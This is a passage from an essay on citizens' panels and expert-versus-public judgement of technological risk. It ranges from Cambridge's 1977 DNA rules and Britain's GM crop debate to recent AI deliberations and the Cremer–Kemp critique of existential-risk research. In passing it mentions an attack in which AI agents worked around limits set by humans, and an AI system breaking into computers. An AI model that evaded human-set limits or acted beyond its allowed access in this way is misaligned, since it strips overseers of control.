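The board's eight members heard scientists on both sides between August and December. They also staged a mock trial, in which rival scientists argued their cases and the board acted as the jury. The board decided that the research could go ahead under extra safeguards. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* describes the meeting in January 1977 at which the council received this verdict. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to extend the ban by 90 days but had to settle for 30. George Wald, a Harvard biologist, remained opposed to the research.

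In February the council turned the proposals into law. It considered 17 amendments to the draft ordinance and passed 14, including all eight the board had recommended. The final vote was unanimous, with even Vellucci in favour, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance (Cambridge City Council, 1977) required each laboratory to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city biohazards committee and train its staff to prevent accidents.

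The council, which had split 5–4 over a temporary ban, agreed unanimously on permanent rules seven months later. The board had several advantages. The city had legal power over laboratories within its limits, and the most sensitive work had stopped, which gave Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a strong reason to cooperate. The board's question, whether certain experiments could proceed and on what conditions, was also narrow enough to answer.

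The group was not representative, however. One official chose the members, and eight people could hardly reflect the opinions of a city of about 100,000. A different official might have picked people who would have banned the work.

The city kept drawing on the members' experience. In December 1977 three of them advised the new biohazards committee on how to monitor the research (Dahl 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). In 1980 the council revived the board to study the use of recombinant DNA in manufacturing (McKibben 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

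Local regulation does not appear to have driven the biotechnology industry away from Cambridge. Fifty years after the hearings, Cambridge Day credited them with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square. Clear rules may have reassured companies, but Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted them anyway.

### GM Nation?

During the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, British ministers insisted that beef was safe. In 1996 they admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. In *The origins of the debate*, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues list this disaster and officials' wish to regain public trust among the influences on GM Nation?, a public debate about whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially.

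The idea for the debate came from the government's advisory commission on biotechnology. The government paid for the debate, but an independent board ran it. The government pledged to take the findings into account but did not promise to follow them. *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) quotes the official aim, which was to inform the government about "the nature and spectrum of the public's views". The Cambridge board, by contrast, had to recommend a decision.

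Anyone could take part in the main debate in June and July 2003. People attended hundreds of meetings, most of them organised locally, and returned more than 36,000 questionnaires. The organisers also recruited 77 people who had no active involvement in the issue. These people met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out about GM crops for themselves and then met again.

Two expert studies ran at the same time. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, led a review of the science, and the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit studied the economics. The public meetings finished only days after the economic study appeared and just before the scientific review did, so most participants argued without the evidence the government had commissioned. The results of large farm trials came out three months later.

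More than half the people who filled in a questionnaire during Britain's open debate on GM crops said they never wanted the crops grown there. An independent team of evaluators doubted that this reflected public opinion. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, put equivalent questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people. They found outright opposition too, but also a great deal of ambivalence that had largely not shown up in the debate.

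The large number of questionnaires did not protect against this error. A random sample of 36,000 would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, against nearly 3 points for a sample of 1,363. But people with strong views are more likely to give up an evening for a meeting. If a third of the public firmly opposes GM crops, and those people are six times as likely as others to respond, they will make up three-quarters of the responses however many people reply.

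The organisers had hoped that the 77 recruits would answer this objection. They treated the recruits as a control group and concluded that the wider public was not "a completely different audience" from the people at the open meetings. The Open University's teaching material on the debate describes how two critics, Campbell and Townsend, challenged this conclusion. The organisers then played it down and stressed that the groups had shown how opinions develop. That was wise, because a random sample of 77 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

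As the group members learned more, they became more sceptical of GM crops, although they also saw more possible benefits, for instance in medicine. They had found much of their information themselves and discussed it with people who had no stake in the outcome, so the public's doubts cannot be due only to organised campaigners at the meetings.

Evaluating such an exercise is hard because people disagree about what counts as success. *Analysis of a normative framework* (2008) explains how the team took criteria from earlier research, such as whether participants were representative and whether they had any influence, and designed ways to measure each one. The debate did poorly on representativeness, but Horlick-Jones and colleagues still concluded that it had produced widespread interest and considered discussion.

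The debate's influence is hard to find. In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize in principle and rejected GM beet and oilseed rape. In the farm trials, the beet and rape had been worse for wildlife than conventional crops and the maize had been better, so ministers could have reached the same decision without a debate. The maize's developer gave up on it within weeks, blaming the conditions attached to the approval, and farmers never grew it commercially.

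### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta held a Community Forum on AI chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forum used deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports the results for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

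The participants met by video over a weekend. Software ran the small groups, managing the speaking queue and prompting people who had not spoken. The agenda had 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. Participants discussed whether a chatbot should remind users that it is a machine, say things that some people find offensive, or act as a romantic partner. Nobody asked them about catastrophic risk, or whether companies should build more powerful systems at all.

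Unlike GM Nation?, the forum had a proper control group. The polling company YouGov asked 16,344 people whether they would like to take part, and 5,476 were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the rest to the control group, which only answered the two surveys.

In Germany, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.91 points among people who took part in the discussion, on a scale with a maximum of 10. It also fell by about 0.45 points in the control group, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In Brazil, support fell by 1.06 points and barely changed in the control group, so the discussion probably did change people's minds there. Across all four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons with the control group were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance.

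It is doubtful that the participants were "highly representative", as Chang and colleagues describe them. Just 39 per cent of the people invited took part, or 9 per cent of those YouGov first approached. About 60 per cent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas a Pew survey that July found that only 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted the results for characteristics such as age, sex and education, but that cannot correct for people who like chatbots being more willing to spend a weekend discussing them.

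### Sixty Belgians and nine messages

The 2024 Belgian panel had a much broader scope. Belgium's foreign ministry organised it while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes how the panel worked.

The organisers sent letters to 16,200 randomly chosen people, of whom 1,170 volunteered. From these they drew 60 by lot, balancing factors such as region, age, sex and education. They sent half the letters to less well-off people, who volunteer less often, and paid each participant 320 euros. Even so, 47 per cent of the panel had been through higher education, against a target of 41 per cent.

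The panel met for three weekends between February and April. It began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields from health to defence. Members then chose their own themes, put questions to experts from universities, business and government, and drafted their conclusions in small groups. On the last day they voted on nine messages and approved them almost unanimously.

The messages covered work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human control over decisions. None was about human extinction or the loss of control over advanced AI. The members came closest to these subjects when they called for global agreements on AI, citing those on nuclear weapons and landmines. They also insisted that humans remain responsible for decisions in war.

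The researchers Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart attended every session of the panel and wrote the sharpest criticism of it, *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026). They argue that the organisers assumed AI would continue to develop and asked only how. With a few exceptions, such as a talk on deepfakes, the experts mainly described what AI could do for people. Members who wondered whether companies should build such systems at all were raising a question outside the panel's remit. Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", meaning that officials use a panel to make existing policy appear to have popular support.

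The point about the question is convincing, and it applies equally to Meta's forum. The claim about the outcome is less convincing, because the panel called AI monopolies unsustainable, suggested a tax on robots and asked whether the current economic model was viable, none of which the technology companies would have wanted to hear. A press release from Press Club Brussels acknowledged a gap between the members' concerns and the EU's new AI law, especially over deepfakes and the environment.

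The timing limited the panel's influence more than anything its members said. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI law in December 2023, two months before the first session, so the organisers hoped instead to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for the next five years. They asked the panel for broad visions rather than recommendations because technical details might soon be out of date, but it is hard to check whether a government has followed a vision. Few journalists came, which the members complained about in their report.

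### The panels of 2025 and 2026

Newer panels have mostly dealt with specific uses of AI. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the design, which included control groups of 273 and 67 people. In 2026, Snohomish County, in Washington state, brought together 40 randomly selected residents for three weekends to consider how the county government should use AI. The residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

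In the largest of these exercises, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in November 2025. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the forum with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but wary of giving them medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if the agent needed a person's approval before finalising an action. These findings are useful to a company designing an agent, but they do not address the danger that worried people after the Hugging Face attack, in which agents worked around the limits that humans had set.

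A Swiss assembly came closer to that danger, because its members chose the issues. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held it over four days in November 2025 and shared the cost with a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes an unusually clear account of who volunteered. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. The table compares everyone who answered a questionnaire with those willing to attend and those who attended.

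| Group | People | University-educated | On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Willing to attend for four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than other respondents, and a weighted draw partly corrected this. The draw could not correct for the roughly nine in ten people who received a letter but never answered the questionnaire. EPFL suspects that some of them felt they knew too little about AI. Those people's reactions to a warning would be the hardest to predict from a panel.

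When asked directly about uncontrolled AI, 63 per cent of respondents said it worried them, slightly more than said so of job losses. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3 per cent of the choices. About 40 per cent of respondents must have picked it, since privacy received 36.4 per cent of the choices and 68 per cent of respondents picked that.

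The 40 members raised this concern in their preamble, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions by itself. But they made no formal proposal for how to set those limits, and the concern was not one of their five main issues, which were the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human and AI creations, and responsible use.

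One explanation is that the members did not consider the danger urgent. Another is that an assembly looks for problems it can propose measures for, and 40 people in Lausanne can imagine a new federal office or a label for human art more easily than a way to control a superintelligence. The second explanation resembles low efficacy in Witte's model of fear appeals, although the members did not avoid the subject altogether.

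The choice of experts may also have influenced the members. Marcel Salathé of EPFL gave the introductory lecture and spoke again the next day, and the assembly later recommended lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the questionnaire, so they might have made this recommendation anyway. Still, a host that might benefit from an assembly's recommendations should let someone else give the opening lecture.

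An inquiry into AI risk can turn to other concerns. In late 2025 the peace group Project Save the World held five weekly discussions for members who had signed up, rather than being drawn by lot, and had promised to study beforehand. The first recommendation in *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (Peace Magazine, 2026) concerned the water and energy that data centres use.

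### Why panellists warm to AI

Members of several AI panels came to view AI more favourably. The table gives the published figures from Meta's forum and the Belgian panel.

| Panel | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Brazil | AI has a positive impact | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Meta, Germany | The same | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Meta, Spain | The same | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Meta, United States | The same | 49.8% | 54.4% |
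| Belgium | I trust AI (out of 5) | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Belgium | The development of AI worries me (out of 5) | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Belgium | AI threatens employment (out of 5) | 2.9 | 1.5 |

In Switzerland, 39 members filled in a questionnaire at the end, and on average they too reported a more favourable view than before.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The Belgian panel had no control group, and Meta's comparison with its control group covered the proposals about chatbots but not the question about AI's overall impact. Some members may also have wanted to please hosts who had treated them well. The Belgian scores are also hard to reconcile with the panel's report. Members gave the threat to employment only 1.5 out of 5, but in their message on work they warned of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions.

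There is better evidence that learning about AI can increase support for it. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises an experiment with a control group in which people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of them. Perhaps many people start with vague fears that examples dispel. But the examples in such studies are useful applications, and seeing AI help a doctor teaches people little about whether a much more powerful system would obey its makers.

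Deliberation sometimes makes people less comfortable with a technology. The British groups became more sceptical of GM crops as they learned about them, and the audience of Nate Soares's lecture at Harvard became more worried about AI after an hour of argument and objections. What people hear probably affects their views more than deliberation itself does. Organisers could test this by giving some small groups the demonstrations first and others the warnings first, then comparing their conclusions. None of the panels described here reports having done so.

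### Putting extinction to a panel

Since the alarm of September 2026, some people have wanted a panel to consider the larger danger. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would be independent of governments and AI companies.

The proposal relies on the stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a slower, safer pace is worth 10 each to the United States and China if both adopt it, and racing ahead is worth 6 to a country whatever the other does. A country that slows down alone gets nothing. Each should then slow down if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do so. The two countries therefore need assurance about each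 other more than they need a world government to force them to slow down. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification, which outside evaluators could partly provide, and a witness that both sides find credible, which could be the assembly.

The first part of this argument is more persuasive than the second. A rival government would learn something it needs to know from an inspector's report that a company has stopped training a model. Beijing could not learn what Washington was going to do from a panel's recommendation unless Washington had agreed to follow it, and the British and Belgian governments made no such promise to their own citizens. An assembly might still make it politically easier for leaders to slow down, which would slightly raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other will do so.

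Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but poorly suited to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. The Cambridge board fits this division only roughly. Its members did not estimate the chance of an epidemic themselves, but they went into enough detail to demand safety manuals and staff training.

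### Indicators as evidence

Cambridge is also the only one of these cases in which a summary indicator clearly helped. The scale from P1 to P4 let the council stop the more dangerous experiments without stopping the rest. It worked because each level came with specific precautions that a laboratory either had or lacked. A councillor who doubted whether P3 was safe enough could ask for further measures, and the board eventually recommended some. A council could not use a clock at 85 seconds to midnight or a 10 per cent chance of extinction to decide what to allow.

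The published programmes of the Belgian and Swiss panels list demonstrations, lectures and questions to experts, but no danger clock, report card or p(doom). The Belgian panel's use of another headline number suggests that organisers should be careful about adding one. Its members cited the International Monetary Fund for the claim that AI would change the jobs of about 60 per cent of workers, but the Fund's figure was for advanced economies, and its worldwide figure was about 40 per cent. The panel left out this condition despite having three weekends and access to experts, much as the media left out the time period from Evan Hubinger's estimate.

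A number can also influence people before they have thought about the subject, as Ezra Karger's study of college graduates suggests. A panel that hears "10 per cent" in the first hour may treat it as the starting point for its later discussion. Organisers could avoid this by asking members for their own views first, then presenting the low and high estimates together and letting the forecasters explain how they reached them. Cambridge's mock trial would suit this well, since a superforecaster and a worried AI researcher could cross-examine each other.

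A panel could also use estimates like those of Saeri and colleagues, which compare the risk with and without practical precautions. Members could ask what those precautions were, what they would cost and whether the remaining risk was acceptable, a question on which experts have no special authority.

A panel could also set the weights for the domains in a composite index, such as the Future of Life Institute's report card. No measurement can establish the right weights, because they depend on what people care about. Panel members could hear the evidence for each grade before choosing the weights, and the institute could publish their ranking beside its own.

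Some organisations are looking for ways for citizens to review expert work on AI. A report by the non-profit Connected by Data, summarised by The Living Library, sets out five models for citizens' assemblies on AI, one of which would review AI summits and scientific reports. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published its plans in July 2026, aims to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. Either could ask a panel to examine a published indicator and require the publisher to reply to the panel's criticisms.

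Deliberative polls could also measure how an indicator affects people's judgement. With 1,500 participants, about as many as in Meta's forum, organisers could give a p(doom) to a random half of the small groups and give the rest the same arguments without a number. They could then estimate the number's effect on answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to require a licence for the most powerful models, to within about 5 percentage points, or slightly more because group members influence one another. Unlike the experiments with headlines, this would show whether the number still mattered after people had spent a weekend questioning the experts who gave it.

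## Who should judge: experts or the public

When informed citizens reject a risk that specialists would accept, or are unconcerned about one that specialists fear, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. Judging a risk involves estimating how likely a disaster is and deciding what chance of it would be worth taking. Much of the argument over whose judgement should count is about whether anyone can separate these two tasks.

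### Where views on AI differ

In 2024 Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts many of the same questions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023.

| View | AI experts | Local officials | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
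| AI's overall effect will be positive | 56% | 22% | 17% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 39% | 48% | 64% |

The comparison is rough because Pew asked about the United States over the next 20 years, while the officials judged AI's overall effect up to 2100 and its effect on jobs in their own communities up to 2050. Still, the experts are so much more hopeful than the other two groups that differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The officials had become more pessimistic since 2022. That year, before the release of ChatGPT, 37 per cent expected a positive effect and 35 per cent a negative one. A year later, the figures were 22 and 55 per cent.

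Although the experts are optimistic about AI, most of them worry about lax regulation. In Pew's surveys, 56 per cent of experts and 58 per cent of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among local officials, support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. But only 30 per cent of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52 per cent did not, so leaving AI to elected officials does not ensure that the people deciding understand it.

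The public is more worried about extinction than the typical AI researcher. In AI Impacts' polls, the median American's estimate of the risk was about twice the median researcher's. But experts also differ widely among themselves, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed, so leaving the matter to experts means choosing which ones. All these surveys predate the alarm of 2026, which may have changed these differences.

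### The case for experts

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the best-known reason to distrust public judgement of frightening risks. The argument in Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, has three premises:

1. A sensible response to a risk depends on its probability as well as on how bad the harm would be.
2. When a danger arouses strong emotions, people think about the harm and neglect the probability.
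3. Politicians respond to what voters fear.

Governments that follow public opinion will therefore spend too much on vivid but unlikely dangers and too little on duller ones that kill more people.

Good evidence supports the second premise. In one experiment, when a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water was described vividly, people would pay no more to remove it even if it was ten times as large. Sunstein also describes the American "summer of the shark" in 2001, when a search of a news database found 940 references to shark attacks in one month. Officials eventually adopted new rules, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, the health department published studies that found little sign of harm, but the figures seemed to make residents more afraid.

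Sunstein proposes giving specialists more power and some protection from political pressure. They would review proposed laws and compare costs with benefits, as a unit in the White House budget office already does for regulations. But he calls it "far too simple" either to ignore irrational fears or to obey every public concern. He thinks a democratic society may overrule specialists when its values justify doing so. Fear is also harmful in itself, so a cheap measure that mainly calms people can be worth taking if information has failed to calm them.

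The argument is weaker for nuclear war or AI than for sharks, because nobody knows the probabilities that the public supposedly neglects. Sunstein accepts that when people cannot assign probabilities, they can reasonably follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A voter who looks only at the worst case may then be reasoning well. But the rule does not identify a clear choice when every option has a terrible worst case. For example, racing to build advanced AI might end in a loss of control, while stopping might let a hostile government build it first.

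Another objection is that public fears express values. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue that people's cultural outlooks shape what they find dangerous, a process they call cultural cognition. Someone who distrusts big business, for example, may be quicker to see danger in nuclear power. If so, handing decisions to insulated experts detaches the law from people's ideas of a good society. They concede that this detachment might be the best defence of Sunstein's plan, since cost-benefit analysis could keep divisive cultural fights out of the law.

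Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that cultural cognition is itself a product of limited rationality. People pick up fears from those around them, and they neglect serious risks as well as exaggerating small ones. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answer that cultural outlooks pervade expert judgements too, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular fears as mistakes. Both sides seem partly right. Outlooks may well explain why people disagree about nuclear power, but someone who would pay the same to avoid a one-in-a-million risk as a one-in-100,000 risk is not obviously expressing a value.

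A simpler argument for experts is that the subject is technical. A sound judgement of an asteroid's path or a model's behaviour requires calculations that most people cannot check, so they should defer to those who can. But expert calculations of very small probabilities are less reliable than they look. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain, a calculated probability is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

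P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the experiment would destroy the Earth in that case, the true risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. This is a reason to be cautious about the figure, but it does not make lay people better at finding flaws in the argument. It supports independent checks by other experts, which the public can insist on and governments can pay for.

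Urgency is also a reason to let experts decide. The Cambridge city council took seven months to agree on rules for genetic experiments, whereas officials might have only hours to deal with an AI system that was breaking into computers. The public can agree in advance on who may act, on what evidence and for how long, much as governments already have a procedure for asteroid warnings. No rules will cover every emergency, so somebody will still need discretion. That justifies a temporary power to shut a system down, but not a permanent right to decide whether companies should build such systems.

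### The case for the public

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that experts cannot measure a risk without making a value judgement. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year in separate accidents, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 500,000 people at once. The second is half as dangerous as the first if judged by average deaths per year, which is 50, but 5,000 times as dangerous if judged by the worst that could happen in a year. The data cannot settle which measure to use, and different measures lead to different policies. Slovic therefore concludes in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that defining risk is "an exercise in power".

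Deciding how much risk is acceptable depends even more plainly on values. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) discusses physicists' assurances about collider experiments that some people feared might destroy the Earth. The paper objects to letting the scientists a laboratory happens to consult set the acceptable risk by their personal standards, which may differ from those of the public and even of risk specialists. A one-in-100-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths. A physicist may be able to estimate the chance, but training in physics doesn't help anyone decide whether the experiment is worth 80 expected deaths, or whether losing everyone at once is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

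A defender of expert judgement can reply that economists could ask people what they value and use the answers in a cost-benefit analysis, which would be quicker than holding an assembly and more representative than listening to whoever turns up. But people's answers about remote risks change enormously with the wording, as Ezra Karger's study of college graduates showed. Somebody also has to decide which answers to count and how to value people not yet born. Discussion gives people a chance to notice and revise conflicting answers, although it does not guarantee that they will.

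According to the argument from consent, it is wrong to expose people to a serious danger without giving them a say. A technology that might cause a global catastrophe exposes everyone, so everyone has a claim to a say. This claim does not depend on whether the public judges well. A competent patient may likewise refuse an operation that the surgeon recommends.

The comparison fails because patients decide only for themselves. If every person had to agree, one person could stop any technology, including a vaccine that would save millions. Stopping a technology also imposes risks, for instance on sick people whom a better AI might have helped to cure. Supporters of public judgement usually mean majority decisions through fair institutions, a weaker but workable form of consent. But even a unanimous American vote on AI would leave out most of the people at risk, because Americans make up about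 4 per cent of the world's population.

### Cremer and Kemp's challenge

Experts may also be unrepresentative or have interests at stake. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this criticism of existential risk studies. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they find in most of the field's best-known books and papers. It combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable for humans to become, or create, beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the total well-being in the universe, so each extra happy life is a gain. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

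Cremer and Kemp think these beliefs are built into the meaning of "existential risk". The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Few people would agree with what that definition implies, which is that if humans lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major new technology, it would be a catastrophe of the same kind as extinction in a nuclear war.

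The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe more neutrally, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He thinks humanity should first make itself safe and then work out what its potential is, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. They accept that nearly everyone would count extinction as such a threat, but expect much more disagreement about other outcomes. The vagueness of the definition also misleads the public. The media have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

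The approach can also justify large sacrifices. One low estimate is that 10 million billion (10^16) people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save an expected 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Cremer and Kemp fear that unscrupulous people could use this reasoning, but do not accuse most believers of wanting to sacrifice anyone.

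Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field's methods is more practical. Researchers tend to list hazards, such as pandemics and AI, and ask whether each could kill everyone, whereas climate scientists also study how exposed and vulnerable a society is and what harm its response might do. Their example is cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere. The particles might not be catastrophic in themselves, but if a nuclear war stopped the programme, the warming they had been masking would arrive very quickly.

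They also accuse the field of assuming that nobody can stop a technology, even though a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed research on using the weather as a weapon. That charge was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because researchers and legislators have since proposed outright bans on superintelligence.

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the scientific study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and which futures are desirable. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions, borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, and recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs. Their boldest proposal is to submit policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and wait for approval from ordinary citizens, who would bear the risk. They kept the substance of these proposals when they republished their paper in 2024.

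They also expect democratic groups to make better decisions, because people who think differently notice different mistakes. In a simple model, 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has only a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. Adding voters cancels out random errors but magnifies shared ones, such as probability neglect. Shared training and funders could produce the same problem among experts.

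Cremer and Kemp also see democracy as a safeguard, partly because surveys show little public support for using nuclear weapons. But Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's experiment about a nuclear attack on Iran showed that this evidence is weaker than they suggest and that the public will not always be cautious.

### Replies to the paper

Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of the research on existential risk. According to Cremer, some senior scholars tried to prevent publication because they feared offending funders. Several grantmakers replied publicly that such criticism would not count against anyone. Those replies offer reassurance about particular funders, but a researcher who depends on a few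 rich donors still has reason to be careful.

Some readers thought the paper covered too much and asserted more than it argued. One complained that it never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. This is a serious gap, because people who are not yet born cannot sit on an assembly and have the most to lose from extinction. If a majority today accepted a small risk of extinction in return for faster growth, it would impose that risk on people who had no vote, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp accuse the experts of doing.

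People with much more ordinary values can also reach the field's main conclusion. Suppose the Earth's population stays at 8 billion unmodified humans for 100,000 years, with lives of about 80 years. That makes 100 million births a year, or 10 trillion people in all. Even if each of them counts for only a hundredth of a person alive today, together they matter as much as 100 billion living people, about twelve times the present population. Somebody with no interest in transhumanism or in filling the universe with happy beings could therefore make preventing extinction a very high priority. The three beliefs matter more for questions such as whether a future without new technology would be a disaster.

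The field has also become more varied. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide its history into three waves and describe only the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged this variety in 2021 but said that no coherent alternative had yet emerged.

The criticism of the definitions is convincing, and researchers can act on it by saying "extinction" when that is what they mean. The case for public approval is stronger for policies than for research. A random group of citizens could sensibly decide whether to accept a ban on some experiments, but they would probably add little to a calculation of how a virus spreads. As Cremer and Kemp themselves say, a moral view's unpopularity does not show that it is wrong.

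### Emergency powers and secrecy

Cremer and Kemp's most worrying charge is that talk of extinction could help governments take powers they should not have. Emergency powers let a government set aside ordinary laws and oversight, and it can justify more of these powers when people are more frightened. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cremer and Kemp call this response the "Stomp Reflex". Securitisation, the process that Juha Vuori studied in the Doomsday Clock, carries this danger.

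Their main example is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden attack helped to justify giving the American president sole power to launch them, and a level of military secrecy that weakened democratic control. They also point to Bostrom's suggestion that if some future technology made mass destruction easy, civilisation might survive only with constant surveillance of everyone. People might wear "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones while officials watched for signs of danger. Bostrom presents this as a response to a hypothetical technology, but adds that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the technology did, an argument that an aspiring dictator could use.

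The evidence that emergency powers do harm is mixed. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers adjusted for severity. But governments may use more powers when a disaster is going badly in ways the measure of severity does not capture. By early December 2026, the alarm over AI had led to bills, company promises and a presidential task force, but no emergency powers over the public. This is a small test of the charge, and a disaster that killed people would be a much harder one.

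The policies that Cremer and Kemp prefer also require some coercion. A government can't enforce a ban on training very powerful AI without inspecting data centres. Inspections would be far less intrusive than putting a camera on every citizen, so it is useful to ask whom a proposed measure would watch and who could end it. Campaigners could reduce the danger of such coercion by asking for measures that a legislature must approve and that expire unless it renews them.

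Imminent deadlines can also cut debate short. If disaster may come "by the end of the decade", a person who asks for another year of discussion can seem reckless. But if people who know about a danger say nothing, developers and officials will decide alone, which is what Jacob Coxon objected to. The nuclear case supports speaking out, since officials who kept so much secret faced less scrutiny of the powers they had taken.

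Before 1986, US federal agencies had to include a worst-case analysis in their environmental impact statements and indicate how probable the worst case was. The Reagan administration replaced this rule with one that required agencies to consider unlikely harms only when there was real evidence for them. Sunstein sees reasons for both versions, because a worst case can draw attention to a neglected problem or make people overreact to a remote one. Warnings about AI would be more useful if they followed the earlier rule and said how probable the worst case is, although the probability would often be a guess.

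Some information is too dangerous to publish, and the public cannot judge information that is withheld from it, so specialists must decide some things in private. This is the last main argument for leaving judgement to experts. In the discussion of Cremer's post, one commenter gave untraceable poisons and biological weapons that could kill everyone as examples. Another had already rejected any suppression of harmful ideas, and a third pointed out that these examples were instructions, while the dispute was about arguments.

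That distinction solves much of the problem. Voters do not need to know how to make a virus more contagious to decide whether laboratories should be allowed to do it. The distinction does not help when the size of the danger depends on the secret itself, as with a flaw in a nuclear command system. In that case a few elected representatives or independent inspectors could examine the details on the public's behalf. Otherwise the people who keep the secret would also decide how much to disclose. Cremer complains that effective altruists too readily treat information as hazardous.

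### Dividing the work

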